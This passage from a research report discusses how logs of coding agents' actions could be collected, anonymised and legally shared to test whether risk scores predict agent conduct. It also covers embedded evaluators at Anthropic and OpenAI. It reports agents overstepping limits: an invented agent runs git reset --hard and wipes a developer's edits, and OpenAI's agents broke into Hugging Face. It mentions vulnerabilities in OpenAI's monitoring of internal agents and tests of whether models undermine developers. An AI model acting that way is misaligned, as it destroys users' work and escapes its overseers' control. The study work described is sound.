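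If the score predicted conduct in the logs but not in the replay, the most likely explanation is that models with different scores had done different jobs. If it predicted choices in the replay but not in the logs, the models may have recognised the replay, or differences between users and permissions may have hidden a real effect in the logs. Assigning jobs to models at random could separate these last two explanations. If the score then predicted conduct, those differences had probably hidden the effect. If it did not, a company would have little reason to use the score to choose an agent, despite the replay result.

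## Privacy, ownership and legal limits on collecting agent logs

Correlations across models, comparisons within one model and matched replays all require logs that show what an agent did and what it could have done instead. Most of these logs are private, often for good reasons. Researchers usually get versions without the commands and files, and most of these tests can't be run on those versions.

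### What each level of protection removes

In the invented session on a developer's laptop, an agent ran `git reset --hard` and wiped out the developer's edits. The full log contains the command, the list of modified files and the user's request, which is enough to code the decision.

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released a record of 43 developers' work with Claude Code and Codex. To protect the developers, they removed the user's messages and the text of all tool inputs and outputs, but kept character counts, token counts, timestamps and pseudonyms. The reset command, `git reset --hard`, would therefore appear as a shell call with 16 characters of input, and so would `git branch --all`, which only lists branches.

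Zhu and colleagues break down the calls by model and by tool, and Claude Code has a separate tool for asking the user a question, so a researcher could still compare lottery scores with how often different Claude versions use that tool. But the data would not show whether a question was about deleting a folder or about the colour of a button.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions, but its data contained even less about each action. Microsoft's telemetry recorded the names of models and tools, times, token counts and whether each call succeeded. It left out prompts, file contents, model outputs and tool arguments, so even the researchers could not look up the commands an agent ran. They published only aggregate figures. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) uses similar records from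 four Microsoft 365 services, again without the content of requests or responses.

| What a researcher has | What remains of the hard reset | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | The command, the modified files and the request | Coded decisions, and replay if someone also saved the full state |
| Log with names and passwords replaced | Usually the command and its context | Coded decisions, though replay may fail |
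| *TraceLab* | A 16-character shell call | Lottery scores against how often models ask questions |
| Copilot telemetry, inside Microsoft | A terminal call that succeeded | Lottery scores against failed calls or turns that users cancelled |
| Published Copilot totals | One of 775 million tool calls | None, without figures for each model |

Full public logs come mostly from one product. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 pull requests, all from Copilot's agent because its trajectories are public. A close reading of 20 of them found that developers often assign the same issue to Copilot several times. These repeats could serve as natural experiments when a developer switches models between attempts, because both models start from the same request and, in most cases, nearly the same code. A researcher needs the full text to check this.

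### Why logs are hard to anonymise

An agent's log includes whatever the agent reads, and much of that may concern people who have never used the agent. Here is an invented excerpt from an agent repairing a shop's refund system:

```
shell    cat config/prod.env
result   DATABASE_URL=postgres://admin:T7rk-vale@db.example.com/orders
shell    ./list_refunds --stuck
result   4471  M. Okafor  m.okafor@example.com  fertility test kit
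shell    git log -1
result   Author: Lena Brandt
         Undo Piotr's change, it broke refunds again
```

The log now holds a working password, a customer's health-related purchase and a complaint about a colleague. Software can find the password and the email address because they follow familiar patterns. It has more trouble recognising that the product name is sensitive or that the complaint could embarrass Piotr. If a filter catches 99.9% of the 100,000 passwords in a collection, 100 will remain, and any one of them could give a thief access.

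Removing every name from agent logs may not hide who is involved. Someone can search the web for a distinctive line of source code, find the public project it came from, and identify the developers from the project's history. A private company's code may reveal an unreleased product even if it identifies nobody.

Heavy redaction also damages the evidence. To judge a deletion, a coder has to know whether the deleted file is the one the agent listed two steps earlier, which is impossible if every file name is blacked out. Replacing each name with its own code throughout the log preserves that link.

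### What an API provider can see

A company that sells access to a model may know little about the results of the model's proposals. When a shop builds an agent on Anthropic's API, the shop's software sends a request, receives a proposed tool call and either runs it or rejects it. The call normally runs on the shop's systems. Anthropic learns the result only if the software includes it in a later request.

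Those requests arrive separately, and one job may involve several agents or conversations. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product, but it cannot reliably join its customers' API calls into sessions. It also can't see any human review after the call. If an agent proposes a $5,000 refund and a manager rejects it, Anthropic's records may look the same as if the shop had paid it.

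Privacy rules limit what Anthropic can see. It groups similar actions and excludes groups with too few calls or customers. This protects small customers, but if only two companies let agents make bank transfers, those transfers may never appear in the results.

Some customers will also be able to keep their own logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an option under which the customer stores the logs and controls the encryption keys while Anthropic runs misuse detection. The bank Wells Fargo helped shape this option, so researchers who want to study banking agents may have to ask the banks for the logs.

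### Collecting public logs without opt-in

Richards and colleagues included developers' sessions in AgentLogs without asking permission. They argue that the tasks, prompts and logs were already visible on each project's "Agents" tab, and that GitHub's policies allow any method of obtaining public data. Asking permission would probably also have biased the collection towards successful sessions. The researchers kept only each user's login name, GitHub number and account creation date, leaving out real names, email addresses and biographies.

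The public also has an interest in these records. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) argues that agents' visible traces reveal a previously hidden level of automation and let researchers study its effects on code quality over time.

However, a developer who types a hurried request into a public project may not expect it to end up in a permanent research collection. The logs were also less visible than the argument implies, because GitHub's website shows them in abridged form and Richards and colleagues downloaded them through an undocumented interface. They left out projects that had already been deleted or made private, but a developer who makes a project private now cannot withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

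GitHub's policy is also narrower than the researchers' summary suggests. It lets researchers use public, non-personal information only if they publish open access. Login names are personal information, and prompts may contain more of it. Ownership is a separate question, because researchers can license the dataset they compiled but cannot change the terms on which each project shares its code.

Testing risk measures is a strong reason to collect logs without opt-in but a weak reason to publish login names, since pseudonyms are enough to show which sessions belong to the same person. Researchers could announce the collection, let developers opt out, scan for passwords and give the full text only to people who apply for it. An opt-out would probably lose fewer failed sessions than an opt-in, because most people do nothing in either case.

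### What data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even when they are public. It also covers pseudonymised data if someone could use additional information to link the data to a person. It does not cover truly anonymous data.

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. Reusing data for scientific research does not count as incompatible if it follows the safeguards in Article 89(1). These require researchers to use no more personal data than they need, and to use data that no longer identify people whenever such data would suffice. Researchers studying hard resets could justify keeping the commands, but would find it harder to justify keeping the developers' names.

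Even with this exception, a university that receives logs from a company needs its own legal basis under Article 6, such as a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. Article 9 adds conditions for health data, which might include the fertility test in the excerpt. Article 14 normally requires the university to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else. It need not do so if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them.

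A company that provides a model is often only a "processor" of its business customers' data, so Article 28 of the GDPR requires it to follow their documented instructions. It can't use a bank's logs for research, for example, unless the bank agrees, and the bank may owe confidentiality to its own clients.

The GDPR therefore permits some research on logs, but it gives outside researchers no right to demand them.

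### Records that other laws require

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Under Article 21, authorities that enforce the Act can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

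These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that repairs code or buys plane tickets will usually fall into neither group. Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not explicitly require a log of the agent's reasoning or of the safer options it had.

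The rules for trading are older and more detailed. Article 25 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions in financial instruments for five years. Article 26 requires their transaction reports to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. A related directive requires firms that use high-frequency algorithms to keep chronological records of their orders, including cancelled ones.

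These records would show the size and timing of an agent's trades but not its forecasts, so they would be ambiguous in the same way as the trades in Alpha Arena. The code for an algorithm also does not necessarily show which language model it uses. A private person whose agent trades memecoins is not an investment firm and does not have to keep such records.

Unlike those two laws, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data, but only from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. A national regulator can require such a company to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their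 results free of charge. If the company lacks the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask for a change to the request and must propose another way to meet it.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system | Its provider and the organisation using it | Six months | Authorities that enforce the AI Act |
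| Orders and transactions in financial instruments | Investment firms | Five years | Financial regulators |
| Data held by very large platforms and search engines | The platform or search engine | None in Article 40 | Regulators, and vetted researchers for approved projects |

Article 40 is the most useful precedent because a regulator, not the company, decides who gets access. A similar rule for agents could let researchers request coded decisions or supervised access to full logs. The rule would also have to specify whether requests go to the model's developer, the company that built the agent or the customer who holds the records.

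### Commercial incentives

The companies that develop models hold many of the best logs, and a validation study would be a test of their own products. Suppose a developer advertises a model as cautious because of its lottery score, then finds that the model destroys uncommitted work twice as often as the previous version. Publishing the result could reduce sales, and nobody outside the company would notice if the developer withheld it.

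Selective publication could make a useless measure look valid. If twenty companies each ran a test at the 5% level on a measure with no predictive power, on average one would find a significant result by chance. If only that company published, the literature would contain one success and no failures. Companies should therefore register such studies before opening the logs and commit to publishing the result.

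Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did with their failed forecast of calculator hacking. A developer also has practical reasons to find out whether a cheap test can predict expensive accidents, but much less reason to share the results.

No developer can run the whole comparison on its own logs, because a correlation across models requires data from dozens of models and each developer mostly sees only its own models. A company that offers models from many developers has access to more. Liu and colleagues counted more than 27 models in one week of Copilot use, close to the 29 or so needed to detect a correlation of 0.5, although many were probably versions of one another. The telemetry they used contained no commands, so Microsoft would have to classify future commands before discarding the text, or ask users for permission to keep it.

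### Classifying logs inside the company

A company could have a language model classify each decision and release only the counts. Outsiders could then learn, without reading anyone's code, how often each model destroyed uncommitted edits. This is feasible on a large scale, since Anthropic has used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

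The labels are difficult to check. When Anthropic validated its classifications of API calls, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. An error like that could make an unsupervised deletion look approved. More elaborate analysis can also go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators had to delegate much of the record review to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the reviewing agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

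A company could address this by running the same classifier on AgentLogs, where anyone can compare the labels with the text. The check would be imperfect because private work may differ from public projects, but it would expose a classifier that can't tell a reset from a harmless command.

Counts can also reveal information about individuals, particularly when someone already knows most of the people in the data. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each published figure. The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε. When ε is 1, adding or removing all of one user's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e (about 2.7).

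For a simple count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Its scale is the largest change that one user can make to the count, divided by ε. If each user may contribute up to 50 actions, then

scale = 50 / 1 = 50, and standard deviation = √2 × 50 ≈ 71.

If a model destroyed uncommitted work 40 times, the published count would have a 22% chance of being negative. The noise would have little effect on a count of 4,000, but many of the actions that matter most are rare.

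The company could instead choose one decision at random from each user, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 1.4. If the 40 destructive acts came from 1,000 decisions by 500 users, and heavy users had the same rate of destructive acts as everyone else, the sample would contain about 20 such acts. The random choice of decisions would then add more variation than the noise, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and half of the decisions would go unused.

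This protects individual users, but a business customer may want protection for all its employees together. If one business could contribute 5,000 actions, the standard deviation would rise to about 7,100. A study that covers only a few large customers can't offer them this protection and still publish a useful count of rare events.

### Secure research rooms and donated logs

Researchers can study sensitive records without taking them away. Statistics Netherlands, whose registers Bokern and colleagues used, lets approved researchers analyse detailed records in a secure environment and checks their results before releasing them. In a similar environment for agent logs, researchers could read the commands, classify the decisions and resolve disagreements about the classifications. They could also run a matched replay there if the company had saved the full state of the project.

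Researchers can run more tests on logs in a secure room than on published counts, but this exposes private text to more people. They would need the customers' agreement and strict rules about passwords. They would also need to know how many sessions the company left out and why, since the company could otherwise remove its worst incidents before they arrived.

Researchers depend less on the company when users donate their own logs. Claude Code and Codex store a log of each session by default, and Zhu and colleagues have published the software they used to collect and anonymise such logs. Users in the EU can also request some of their data under Article 20 of the GDPR, which covers personal data that they provided and that a company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. A donation must not harm other people's rights, so a developer can't simply hand over the refund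 log with M. Okafor's purchase in it. If the code belongs to an employer, the employer would normally have to agree too.

Zhu and colleagues found that the stored logs of both products contain the agent's reasoning only in encrypted form. Even a developer who donates complete logs can therefore show that an agent reset a project, but not what it wrote in its reasoning beforehand.

Donated collections such as *SWE-chat* also miss the sessions that developers keep private. A better study would enrol developers in advance and collect every session from then on. Software on the developer's computer could classify the decisions and send only the labels and a few full examples that the developer had approved for checking.

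### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

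Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over reports, partly because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The conflict is hard to avoid because details of how a company trains its models may be both a trade secret and evidence about risk.

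On 15 October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can challenge the redactions publicly. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. It could therefore probably study agents that Anthropic's own employees use, but not agents that handle customers' money.

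METR has some experience with confidential material. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which limit which staff know what. METR has also published work based on special access. On 20 October and 5 November, it released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Between those dates, it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

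OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including training data, source code and monitoring systems.

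Apollo's assignment is the closest to a study of logged conduct. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test several claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

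Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, similarly criticises OpenAI's ability to withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons and to choose which staff Apollo interviews. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. These limits matter less for a study with a fixed list of decisions than for an open-ended investigation, as long as the evaluators can verify that the list is complete.

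None of the announced projects appears to compare lottery scores with conduct. An embedded team could do this without using customer data by giving lottery measures to the models that employees use, registering predictions and then coding those models' decisions in the employees' sessions. But employees of AI companies may supervise agents unusually closely, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI alone is likely to have enough different models in use for a convincing correlation. The evaluators would need to apply the same coding rules at several companies and combine the results. Reuters describes a safeguard under discussion that would make this harder by preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.
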